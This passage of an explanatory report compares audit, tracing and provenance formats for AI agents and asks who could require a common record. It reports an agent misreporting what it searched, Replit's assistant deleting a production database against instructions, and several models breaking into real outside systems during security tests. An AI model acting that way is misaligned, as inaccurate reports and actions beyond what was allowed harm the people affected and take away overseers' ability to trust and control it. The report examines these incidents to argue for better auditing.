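But waiting for a better design would have left Wi-Fi networks unprotected in the meantime. Thaler and Aboba also found that a standard can survive early flaws if it leaves room for changes. Engineers could replace WEP because the wider Wi-Fi standard allowed it, though WEP itself could not be extended. This favours agreeing early on a simple, extensible format over waiting until everyone accepts a complete one.

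That advice suits formats better than rules about conduct. Two file formats that record the same facts offer little useful competition, so merging them or converting between them loses little. Merging rules that require different amounts of disclosure means choosing one level, and the firms being checked have a reason to prefer the lower one. Keeping such rules separate preserves the stricter option, and a public comparison like Home Depot's can strengthen the weaker one.

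## Audit and provenance formats for AI agents

The formats for recording what AI agents do are new, so authors whose formats do the same job could still merge them with little work. An AI agent's language model chooses each step and the tools for it, such as a mail account or a bank's payment service, whereas an ordinary payment program follows steps its programmers wrote in advance. An agent may choose different steps each time, pass part of the work to another agent, and ask for more permission halfway through, so its records need to cover more.

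### Six questions about one payment

Suppose Alice asks the bakery's office agent to pay a flour supplier's invoice for €1,240.

1. Alice types her request. She has already allowed the agent to make payments of up to €2,000.
2. The office agent reads the invoice and passes the job to a payments agent, which the bakery's accounting firm runs.
3. The payments agent calls the bank's transfer tool with an amount and an account number.
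4. The bank replies that the transfer went through.

A week later the supplier complains that no money has arrived, and it turns out that the payment went to someone else's account. Anyone investigating needs answers to six questions:

- Which agent made the transfer?
- For whom was it acting?
- What permission did it have?
- What exactly did it do?
- What was the result?
- Could the people who kept the records have altered them?

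*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar dispute. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline. The user receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket and, without linked records, cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake. Payment logs have the same weakness, since they typically record that a payment happened but not who wanted or approved it.

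### Traces from OpenTelemetry and OpenInference

Many developers already trace their agents to find faults. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for the steps of a program that uses generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate steps for invoking an agent and for running a tool, so a trace of the payment might look like this:

```
invoke_agent office-agent
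├─ chat  (a call to the language model)
└─ invoke_agent payments-agent
   ├─ chat
   └─ execute_tool bank_transfer
```

Each step has a start time and a duration, and developers can attach the model's name, the length of the text it processed, the messages and the details of the tool call. An engineer can use these records to find out why the payment took 40 seconds. They are less useful for settling the dispute, because the conventions do not require developers to record the permission or the policy behind an action. Tracing standards also do not protect records from alteration, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric*, a report on an open-source recorder for agents. And the trace covers only the bakery's side unless the accounting firm's software continues it and the firm shares its part.

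The names in OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five consecutive versions, from 1.37 to 1.41. One version renamed the field for the model's supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and another split the step for invoking an agent into two kinds. OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development" and tells makers of existing instrumentation to keep their current names by default and offer the new ones as an option. Two products following the conventions can therefore use different names. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there by 21 August.

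The main rival to OpenTelemetry's naming scheme is OpenInference, from Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools. OpenInference uses the name `llm.input_messages` for the messages sent to a model, where OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.input.messages`. Arize says the two sets of names overlap in content but differ in maturity and governance. *Four schemas, ~90% the same problem* compares them with two more, OpenLLMetry and Langfuse, and calls convergence on OpenTelemetry "real but uneven".

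Arize's own actions support that judgement. In May 2026 its free product Phoenix began automatically converting OpenTelemetry's names to OpenInference's, according to Arize's *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion* (2026). Arize has advised developers to use OpenInference for new work, but it also expects the two to converge as OpenTelemetry's conventions settle, and it promises to update its recording code so that customers need not change theirs. The direction of the conversion is a poor guide to which names will survive, because it runs from OpenTelemetry, the likely winner, to OpenInference, the likely loser, as it did when Sender ID read SPF's records. Arize's promise to switch is better evidence that OpenTelemetry's names will survive, because Arize maintains OpenInference.

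### A chain of three records

Traces help the people who run an agent, whereas Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format for people who need to check up on it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. Every record has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the record before or after the action. Here is a shortened record of the office agent handing over the job:

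```
{ "agent_id": "urn:agent:office.bakery.example",
  "action_type": "delegation",
  "action_detail": {
    "delegate_agent_id": "urn:agent:payments.ledger.example",
    "delegate_trust_level": "L2",
    "task_description_hash": "77d0..." },
  "outcome": "success",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution",
  "prev_hash": "b61c..." }
```

The last field links the records into a chain. To fill it in, the recorder takes the whole previous record, writes it in a fixed layout so that every computer produces the same text, and computes its hash. The payments agent would keep its own chain. With invented and shortened hashes, it might start like this:

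| Record | What it describes | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Agent calls `bank_transfer` | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Bank reports success | 9c07 | d852 |

Suppose the accounting firm edits record 2 to hide which account the money went to. The edited record has a new hash, say e488, but record 3 still contains the old one, 9c07. A checker who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch and reports that the chain breaks at record 3.

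But the firm can repair the chain by replacing 9c07 with e488 in record 3. No later record contains the old hash of record 3, so all the hashes match again. With a longer chain, the firm would only have to compute a few more hashes. Hash chaining therefore catches accidents and intruders who can reach only part of a log, but it doesn't catch edits by the log's owner unless somebody outside holds one of the later hashes. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and signatures made with the agent's own key don't solve this problem, because the firm runs the agent and can sign the edited records again.

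Sharif's draft recommends several remedies, mostly for agents with stronger proof of identity, but requires none of them. The closing record of a session contains a hash of the whole session, which the firm can deposit with an outsider. An outside authority can timestamp individual records. A separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and the bank, can write the records and sign them with its own key.

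The format covers some of the six questions better than others. It identifies both agents but has no field for Alice, the person they acted for. It records permission only indirectly, through a "trust level" for how well the agent proved its identity and an optional list of constraints on the delegated task. The delegation record also has no field for the payments agent's session number, so an investigator would have to match the two chains by agent, time and task hash.

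To protect privacy, the records contain hashes of tool inputs and outputs, and the draft forbids storing the originals in the trail. If somebody kept the original payment request, the investigator can hash it and compare the result with the record to verify the account number. Otherwise, the hash is of little use. Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to, because someone who already knew the payee and the layout of the request could find the amount by trying every value from €0.01 to €10,000. An ordinary computer can check those million guesses in seconds.

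Deleting personal data from a chain is also awkward. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original record's hash, so the next record still has something to match. The chain doesn't protect the tombstone's other contents, such as the reason given for the deletion, because the hash was computed from the original record.

The August version added timing rules. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the recorder must write entries before and after the agent moves money. The earlier entry shows that somebody or something authorised the payment, which a log written afterwards cannot prove. An agent that pays a bakery's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the extra entry would be optional for Alice's payment.

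By contrast, an error in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, never stops the agent under the default settings. This is sensible for a developer who doesn't want a logging fault to halt the business, but an agent could then pay an invoice without leaving a record.

### Receipts from an outside log

The simplest way to stop a log's owner from rewriting it is to give evidence of each record to someone else as soon as it exists. An IETF working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is designing a general method for this, which started with software suppliers in mind. For the payment, it would work roughly as follows:

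1. The accounting firm's recorder signs a statement containing the hash of record 2.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which another organisation runs.
3. The service adds the statement to a log that it can only extend, and returns a signed receipt.
4. The firm stores the receipt with the record.
5. An investigator later hashes the record and compares it with the signed statement and the receipt.

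If the firm has since edited record 2, the hashes differ. Recomputing the rest of the chain doesn't hide the edit, because the firm cannot change the service's log. The method resembles the Merkle-tree logs of Certificate Transparency.

A receipt shows that a record existed in a certain form, but not that it was accurate. It also cannot reveal records that the firm never sent. Browsers refuse certificates that lack log timestamps, whereas no bank currently has to refuse a transfer when the agent lacks a receipt. Banks could add such a rule, since they see every transfer before it happens.

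### Linking the request to the payment

Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, observe that no single party sees everything that happens, so in their architecture each participant records its own part. Alice's app records her request and any approval she gives, the office agent records the delegation, the payments agent records the call to the bank, and the bank records the transfer.

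A shared "audit context" travels with the request from one participant to the next so that an investigator can join their records later. It contains an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, the identity of whoever is acting and, where relevant, the person they are acting for. A web request could include it in a header. An existing standard passes trace identifiers this way, but Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the standard would need to be extended to cover identity, delegation and authorisation.

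The architecture also allows permission to change during a task. If the invoice had been for €2,600, the payments agent would have had to ask Alice to raise her limit, and a separate record would show when she did so and for which payment. A log that stored only the initial permission would make the transfer look unauthorised.

The draft offers two protections against alteration, attestation (signed evidence about the software that produced a record) and SCITT receipts. An auditing system may use either, both or neither. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that keeps its own records can produce useful data but cannot, by itself, give a third party proof that the agent's owner cannot deny. They therefore separate the store of records from the agent, though they also allow each agent to run its own store, which requires more trust in its operator.

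In principle, this design lets an investigator answer all six questions, but it depends on every party taking part. If the bank doesn't keep compatible records or pass on the audit context, the investigator has only the accounting firm's account of what happened at the bank. This is the bootstrapping problem from the first section, with at least four parties in each transaction. The draft is also still a plan for a format, with sample records and a list of possible work for the IETF.

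PROV offers a different way to connect the steps. It is a vocabulary for describing where things came from, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, issued it in 2013. It has three basic types: entities, such as documents and data; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, meaning people, organisations or software responsible for them. In PROV, the payment looks like this:

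```
transfer order   wasDerivedFrom     invoice
transfer order   wasGeneratedBy     payment run
transfer order   wasAttributedTo    payments agent
payments agent   actedOnBehalfOf    office agent
office agent     actedOnBehalfOf    Alice
```

If a fraudster had changed the account number on the invoice before the office agent read it, the investigator could find the cause by following the line from the order to the invoice. PROV-AGENT, a research model, extends this vocabulary with terms for AI agents in scientific workflows, so that other scientists can trace and reproduce a result. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, judge that such models formally record what caused what but only partly cover identity and authority. PROV describes relationships but does not protect the records from tampering, so its users also need signatures or an outside log.

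### When the agent describes its own reasons

None of these formats reliably shows why the payments agent chose the account it did. Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, argue that nobody can reliably infer an agent's reasons from its actions afterwards. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the same component in two runs, and the recorded actions are identical. In one run it is working through every layer in order, and in the other it is following up an error message that pointed there.

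Vispute and Kadam propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent states at each step what it intends, what it observed and what it concluded. The record also includes the agent's plan, any revisions to it, and the chain of people and systems that gave the agent authority. Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent can give a false or invented explanation. They compare the record to a doctor's case notes, which are also the author's own account but still help others review the work.

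In one observed case, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn. To catch such errors, the system also records tool calls, commands and file changes independently, and stores them where the agent cannot change them. A program then compares the agent's report with these records and gives the report a score between 0 and 1. If the payments agent reported using the supplier's account number but sent the bank a different one, the comparison would reveal it.

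The comparison checks what the agent did but not the reasons it gave. The operator controls both sets of records, so the comparison protects the operator from the agent but doesn't protect anyone else from the operator. Vispute and Kadam report only a preliminary deployment, on an agent that diagnoses faults.

### How much an investigator can reconstruct

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested whether existing toolkits record enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. Solozobov ran the same program on a sample trace from each of six widely used systems, looking for seven things: the inputs, the policy applied, the operator's identity, the permission, the model's reasoning, the action, and the state of the world afterwards. Each trace's score is the share of the seven the program recovered, with partial recovery counting as half.

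| System | Score | What the program could not fully recover |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| OpenAI Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| LangSmith | 71.4% | Reasoning, state afterwards |
| Anthropic's Claude tool use | 71.4% | Reasoning, policy |
| OpenTelemetry, as used by Google's Vertex | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, permission, state afterwards |
| Model Context Protocol | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, operator's identity; inputs and state afterwards only in part |

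The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting AI programs to tools. In all six cases, the program recovered the action but not the reasoning, and the policy was available in only three. For Alice's payment, an investigator could probably establish that the agent sent the transfer, but might not learn which rule allowed it.

Solozobov also applied the method to a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. He could recover 42.9% of the seven items from public reports, including what the assistant did but not the policy or permission under which it acted.

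The pilot is too small to rank the systems. Each score comes from a single hand-written example made to demonstrate Solozobov's software, rather than from an agent at work, and Solozobov classified the results without a second reviewer. The Bedrock example scored well on policy because it happened to include a policy name, "refund-policy-v3". Without that name, its score would have dropped to 71.4%. Real traces could score higher, because companies add their own fields, or lower, because they remove sensitive ones.

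Two of the results have support beyond the examples. OpenTelemetry scores low partly because its conventions don't require a policy or a permission. The missing reasoning fits Vispute and Kadam's argument that an explanation has to be recorded at the time. Solozobov plans a larger study in which two people will classify 20 to 50 real traces for each system.

### What the official standards bodies are writing

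Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and significant changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and helping user organisations oversee it. Two standards in preparation would explain how to comply.

ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, comes from a joint committee of ISO and IEC. The two bodies voted on a draft from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, in parallel with their European counterparts (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, now gives the number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft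 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*).

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version that national bodies received for comment in May, sets requirements for choosing which events to log and for storing and protecting the logs. It lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a required reference, so the two do not compete. Smith says this division is deliberate. The international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so that companies following the European standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

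Neither standard is likely to require one agent format over another. According to VDE's summary, the draft ISO/IEC text lists what logs should contain, such as error messages, times, components and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, but imposes no fixed schema. An annex gives only a sample structure that companies can adapt. The bakery's accounting firm and its bank could therefore both comply and still keep logs that no single program can read. The summary also does not mention one agent delegating work to another, the step that mattered most in Alice's payment.

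Sharif presents compliance with these standards as an advantage of the Agent Audit Trail, but the draft misdescribes both. It calls ISO/IEC 24970 a standard for AI life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 a standard for transparency, when both are about logging. A company should check the draft's mapping before relying on it.

### Who stands behind the proposals

| Proposal | Backers | Status in late 2026 |
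|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions | An open-source project with many corporate contributors | In use, but still marked "Development" |
| OpenInference | Arize | In use in Arize's products |
| Agent Audit Trail | Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd | Individual Internet-Draft, live until 19 February 2027 |
| Audit architecture | Kühlewind (Ericsson) and Birkholz (Fraunhofer SIT) | Individual Internet-Draft, live until 11 March 2027 |
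| SCITT | An IETF working group | Its architecture was still a draft in September |
| PROV-AGENT | Researchers | A model for scientific workflows |
| Agent Execution Record | Two Oracle engineers | A paper and a reference implementation |
| NovaFabric | One developer | Open-source software, version 0.107.0 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | Final draft in June |
| prEN 18229-1 | Joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI | Draft for comment in May |

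At least two Internet-Drafts devoted to audit records for agents were active in early December 2026, and neither had the backing of a working group. Anyone can post a draft without IETF approval, so the "Standards Track" label on Sharif's shows only what the author hopes it will become. Sharif's first version, from March, would have expired on 29 September if the August version had not replaced it. Birkholz is also the lead author of a separate draft, Verifiable Agent Conversations, which the audit architecture could use to record a user's exchanges with an agent. Overlapping authorship makes it easier to merge drafts or divide the work between them.

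Internet-Drafts take little effort to write or abandon, so their number is a poor guide to how fragmented the field will become. Sharif writes that the August version responds to feedback from independent implementers, which suggests some outside interest, but gives no usage figures.

### True rivals and layers

The accounting firm could use several of these proposals together. Its engineers could trace the payments agent with OpenTelemetry, a separate component could write an audit record of each transfer, a SCITT service could issue receipts, and PROV could describe how the transfer order came from the invoice. ISO/IEC 24970 would govern which events the firm had to log. NovaFabric, built by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, is close to this. It stores each run of an agent in its own format and otherwise relies on existing standards, including OpenTelemetry's conventions, PROV, a signature format for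 software suppliers, and CycloneDX.

The formats really compete in only two jobs. The first is naming the steps in a trace, where OpenInference competes with OpenTelemetry. Translating between them is easy, and Arize already does it, so firms lose little by using either while the names settle.

The other job is keeping an audit record of what an agent did and on what authority. Sharif's records, the sample records in the audit architecture, the Agent Execution Record and NovaFabric's stored runs all do this, so a firm would have little reason to keep more than one of them. But they have somewhat different purposes. Sharif emphasises evidence for regulators, Kühlewind and Birkholz want records that several companies can join together, and Vispute and Kadam want to compare an agent's reasoning across thousands of runs.

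Converters would help less with audit records than with traces, because renaming a field breaks Sharif's chain, just as it breaks a signature. The draft permits exports to syslog and spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet may not be the authoritative version. A firm that switched signed formats would have to keep its old records, and software that can check them, for as long as anyone might dispute a payment.

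## Who could require a common record for AI agents

Nobody who handles a payment like Alice's has to insist on an audit record, so developers of the rival formats are under little pressure to merge them. Over the same period, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other consolidated quickly.

### How the connection protocols consolidated

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and within a year its competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that Anthropic had donated MCP to the foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The Stack reported that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000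 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects.

IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) for communication between agents in March 2025, and Google launched a rival, Agent2Agent (A2A), a month later. On 29 August, IBM and Google announced that the protocols would merge. *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) describes the terms. IBM's team stopped developing ACP and contributed its technology to A2A, Blair joined A2A's steering committee for IBM, and IBM's own agent platform switched to A2A. An adapter and a migration guide helped existing users move. As with OpenTracing and OpenCensus, conversion went only from the old project to its successor, and the old project closed.

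A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and the protocol joined MCP's foundation in August. The two protocols have different uses. In Alice's payment, the office agent could use A2A to read the payments agent's "agent card", which describes what that agent can do and how to reach it. The office agent could then use A2A to hand over the invoice, and the payments agent could use MCP to call the bank's transfer tool.

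Adoption figures come from the protocols' own hosts. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations rose from about 50 to over 150 in a year, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. Use in products is better evidence of adoption. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps.

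### Why audit records did not follow

The most likely explanation is that a connection protocol benefits both sides immediately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers had been writing separate code for every pairing of agents built on different frameworks. A shared protocol, like a shared log schema, lets each firm write one connection instead. Even the first two firms benefit as soon as one's agent can hand work to the other's.

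Most audit records are never read. If one payment in 5,000 leads to a dispute, and a good record then saves the accounting firm €200 in staff time, keeping records saves the firm an average of 4 cents per payment. If the firm's own agent caused the error, the record could also help the bakery recover its €1,240 from the firm.

Roberts and Ziosi likewise write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that connection standards need "little incentivisation", while standards that protect outsiders typically need pressure from regulators, customers or a firm's concern for its reputation. They take this from earlier research, but their interviews with 50 experts on AI standards support part of it, as interviewees blamed weak incentives for the low adoption of international AI standards.

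Other explanations fit less well. The audit formats are younger than MCP, but IBM's protocol merged when it was only five months old. The audit formats also lack large backers, but the small payoff may be why. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could promote an audit record through the foundation they already fund.

Payment protocols are a harder test of the explanation. They benefit agents and shops immediately, yet Google, OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard each introduced their own. An early benefit creates demand for a common protocol, but companies with their own networks to protect may still compete over whose becomes the standard.

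New kinds of record keep appearing. In *EIO-Agents* (October 2026), Bousetouane proposed a record of an agent's test results, to be kept alongside the records of its actions. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, a company in the field, and describes the proposal as a first step towards a common standard.

### Card networks and registered agents

Payment networks come closest to refusing agents that lack credentials. When Mastercard launched its Agent Pay programme in April 2025, it said it would require agents to register and pass verification before they could pay. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes the product documentation: "Only registered agents can transact". That October, Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, described how it works in shops:

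1. Mastercard verifies the agent and gives it a unique identity.
2. The agent receives an "agentic token", a cryptographic credential that protects the card details and shows everyone involved that an agent is paying.
3. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website. The company that relays the site's traffic can check the signature and block agents the shop does not trust.
4. At checkout, the agent enters a code based on the token in the ordinary card fields, so the shop needs no new software.
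5. Shops that want closer integration can also receive data on what the customer intended to buy, including the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. The shop can use this as an audit trail in a dispute.

On the same day, Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which also lets shops verify agents. Both networks worked with Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites.

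These rules check who the agent is before it buys something. They don't make a payment depend on a log of the agent's steps, so a registered agent with no audit trail can still pay. They work best with agents that identify themselves, because an agent that types its user's ordinary card number into a checkout may look like the user. Alice's payment was a bank transfer, which doesn't go through a card network.

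Payment companies' rules for AI agents are still developing. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for automated purchases to 18 April 2026. Visa also runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real shops. *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that PayPal's terms for a new type of agent payment took effect on 23 November.

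Work on a shared record of permission is further along than work on a shared audit trail. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, began writing specifications for agent payments. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. The two contributions already work together. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof record of what the user approved. People from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group, so the two largest rivals are negotiating in one place. A shared record of permission would show who gave permission, to which agent and within what limits, while the card networks' existing records show what the agent then paid.

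The companies have not settled who will enforce the rules. In August, Adams (2026) reported in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that Visa and Mastercard had joined about two dozen other firms in a second group to standardise authorisation. In November, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) described the two networks as competing to control the rules on agents' permission to pay.

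### Other possible gatekeepers

| Gatekeeper | When it could refuse an agent | What it asks for now |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Before the agent enters | A signature, if the site chooses to check |
| App stores | Before listing the app | Rules for apps in general |
| Cloud and model providers | Before the agent runs | An account and agreement to the terms of use; detailed logs are mostly the customer's choice |
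| Large buyers, including governments | Before signing a contract | Whatever the contract requires |
| Insurers | Before selling cover, or when a claim arrives | Depends on the insurer |

Websites have shown that they want to know when an agent is visiting. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity's shopping agent did not identify itself. But a website gains little from keeping a stranger's audit trail, so it will probably demand only a signature that identifies the agent. App stores have less reach because an agent that runs on a company's server never passes through one.

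Cloud providers could turn on a standard log for every agent they host. But each provider sees only its part of a transaction, and a customer who dislikes the rule can switch to another provider. The Agentic AI Foundation has wider reach, because a field for audit data in A2A would travel between companies with each task. The foundation also hosts agentgateway, a program that sits between agents and the systems they use and enforces policies. Such a gateway could write records that the agent cannot change, as Sharif's draft recommends.

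Roberts and Ziosi explain why large buyers may have less influence here than in other industries. In some sectors a dominant company requires its suppliers to obtain certificates, and the practice spreads up the supply chain. AI models serve so many sectors that no single buyer has comparable power. A government could still set a requirement for its own agents, as the US directive did for agency email domains, but none appears to have prescribed an audit format for agents.

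Insurers see the cost of poor records when a claim arrives. Some have excluded AI from general policies, and the start-up AIUC offers cover for agents that pass its own certification. Insurers need evidence that settles claims, and several record formats could provide it, so insurance is more likely to increase record-keeping than to produce a common format.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

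Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

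If the bakery uses a recruitment agent and a rejected applicant complains eight months later, the bakery could already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

None of these articles sets a record format. Article 12 lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. The harmonised standards being prepared to support the Act also do not prescribe a layout for records.

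The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems such as recruitment software and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May, EU negotiators agreed to delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Commission could still push towards one format. It can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not deliver suitable standards. Hennessy and Mügge (2026) find in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission can also influence those bodies formally and informally, but that doing so could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting.

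### Guidance elsewhere

The United States has no comparable logging law. As of October 2025, Faveri and colleagues found no federal law or regulation that applied to language models and agents. NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards. Its cybersecurity centre also consulted on agents' identity and authorisation, including how to log an agent's actions and trace them to the person who authorised them. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for limiting what agents can do and keeping people accountable. Both governments' guidance is voluntary.

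NIST's work could still matter if large customers write it into contracts. US guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) had a similar effect, though it left two formats in use.

### The break-ins during 2026 tests

A public failure can push an industry towards a common standard, as the Bhopal disaster did for the chemical industry. AI companies had several such failures in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

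These incidents do not appear to have produced a shared reporting format. The companies published or confirmed their own cases separately, so each decided what to tell the public. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a company whose systems a model entered may still not receive a usable record.

A common report would be simpler than a full audit format, because the affected company mainly needs to know when the model entered its systems, which network addresses it used, which accounts and files it reached, and whether it changed anything. But unlike the chemical companies after Bhopal, the AI companies have no trade association whose membership depends on following a code.

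### How strict the first rule should be

Earlier standards suggest that initial rules can be too strict or too lenient. The FSC's strict rules drove forest owners to set up rival schemes, while DMARC's lenient ones let many domain owners stop at `p=none`. Staged rules can avoid both problems, but whether they do depends partly on who decides when the next stage begins.

| Design | Who sets the pace | Result so far |
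|---|---|---|
| DMARC policies | Each domain owner | Many never move beyond `none` |
| Certificate Transparency in Chrome | Chrome | From one type of certificate to all new public ones |
| Gmail's rules for bulk senders | Gmail | Refusals increased, but a policy of `none` is still enough |
| EU logging duties | EU legislators | Start postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | Registration required from the start |

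Mastercard could start with a strict rule without cutting anyone off because agentic tokens were new, and no shop or agent depended on them yet. Chrome's rule similarly covered only certificates issued after a set date. A bank could do the same by requiring audit records only for agent accounts opened on or after a certain date.

A common-record requirement could also begin with large payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that payments above €1,000 make up 5% of a bank's agent payments but 60% of the money. A rule for only those payments would cover most of the potential losses.

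Bousetouane's proposal adds another kind of stage, based on the strength of the evidence. An automated check can recommend blocking an agent's release only if the agent's use is prohibited or a failure is proven. A failure counts as proven only if a program or a person has confirmed it using evidence of what the agent itself did. If only an AI judge reports a failure, a person reviews the agent. A bank could do the same with payments. If Alice's limit is €2,000 and the agent requests €2,600, a program can refuse the transfer, but an invoice that merely looks odd should go to a member of staff.

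A staged rule can still fail if gatekeepers compete, because agents may leave a network that demands more evidence for a more lenient one, as timber firms moved to schemes with easier rules. Customers, however, may give networks a reason to be strict. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that many shoppers are reluctant to let agents spend their money. Networks could reassure them with a strict rule on permission.

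### Five predictions

The probabilities below are rough judgements based on the historical cases and the state of the proposals in early December 2026.

1. On 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's main logging duties begin, no EU law, common specification or harmonised standard will require one named record format for agents (90%). A text with that effect, published in the EU's Official Journal by then, would refute this.
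2. By 31 December 2027 the FIDO Alliance will publish a specification for recording a user's permission for an agent payment that draws on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent (75%). The prediction fails if there is no such specification, or if it uses only one of the two. Both contributions came from companies that had already cooperated on them.
3. By 31 December 2027 OpenTelemetry will declare the core names in its generative-AI conventions stable, and Arize's recording code will write them (60%). It fails if the names are still marked "Development" or if Arize's code still writes only OpenInference's. Arize has promised to make this change, but OpenTelemetry has kept revising the names.
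4. The IETF will not publish an RFC defining an audit record specifically for AI agents before 1 January 2028 (90%). A single such RFC would refute this. DKIM took almost two years from its announcement to publication with Yahoo and Cisco behind it, and no working group had adopted an agent audit draft by December 2026.
5. By 31 December 2028 Visa or Mastercard will refuse payments from registered agents that lack a verifiable record of the user's permission (55%). If both networks' rules still allow those payments on that date, the prediction is wrong. The networks already control registration, but they would have to turn away business from agents whose developers had not yet adopted the record.
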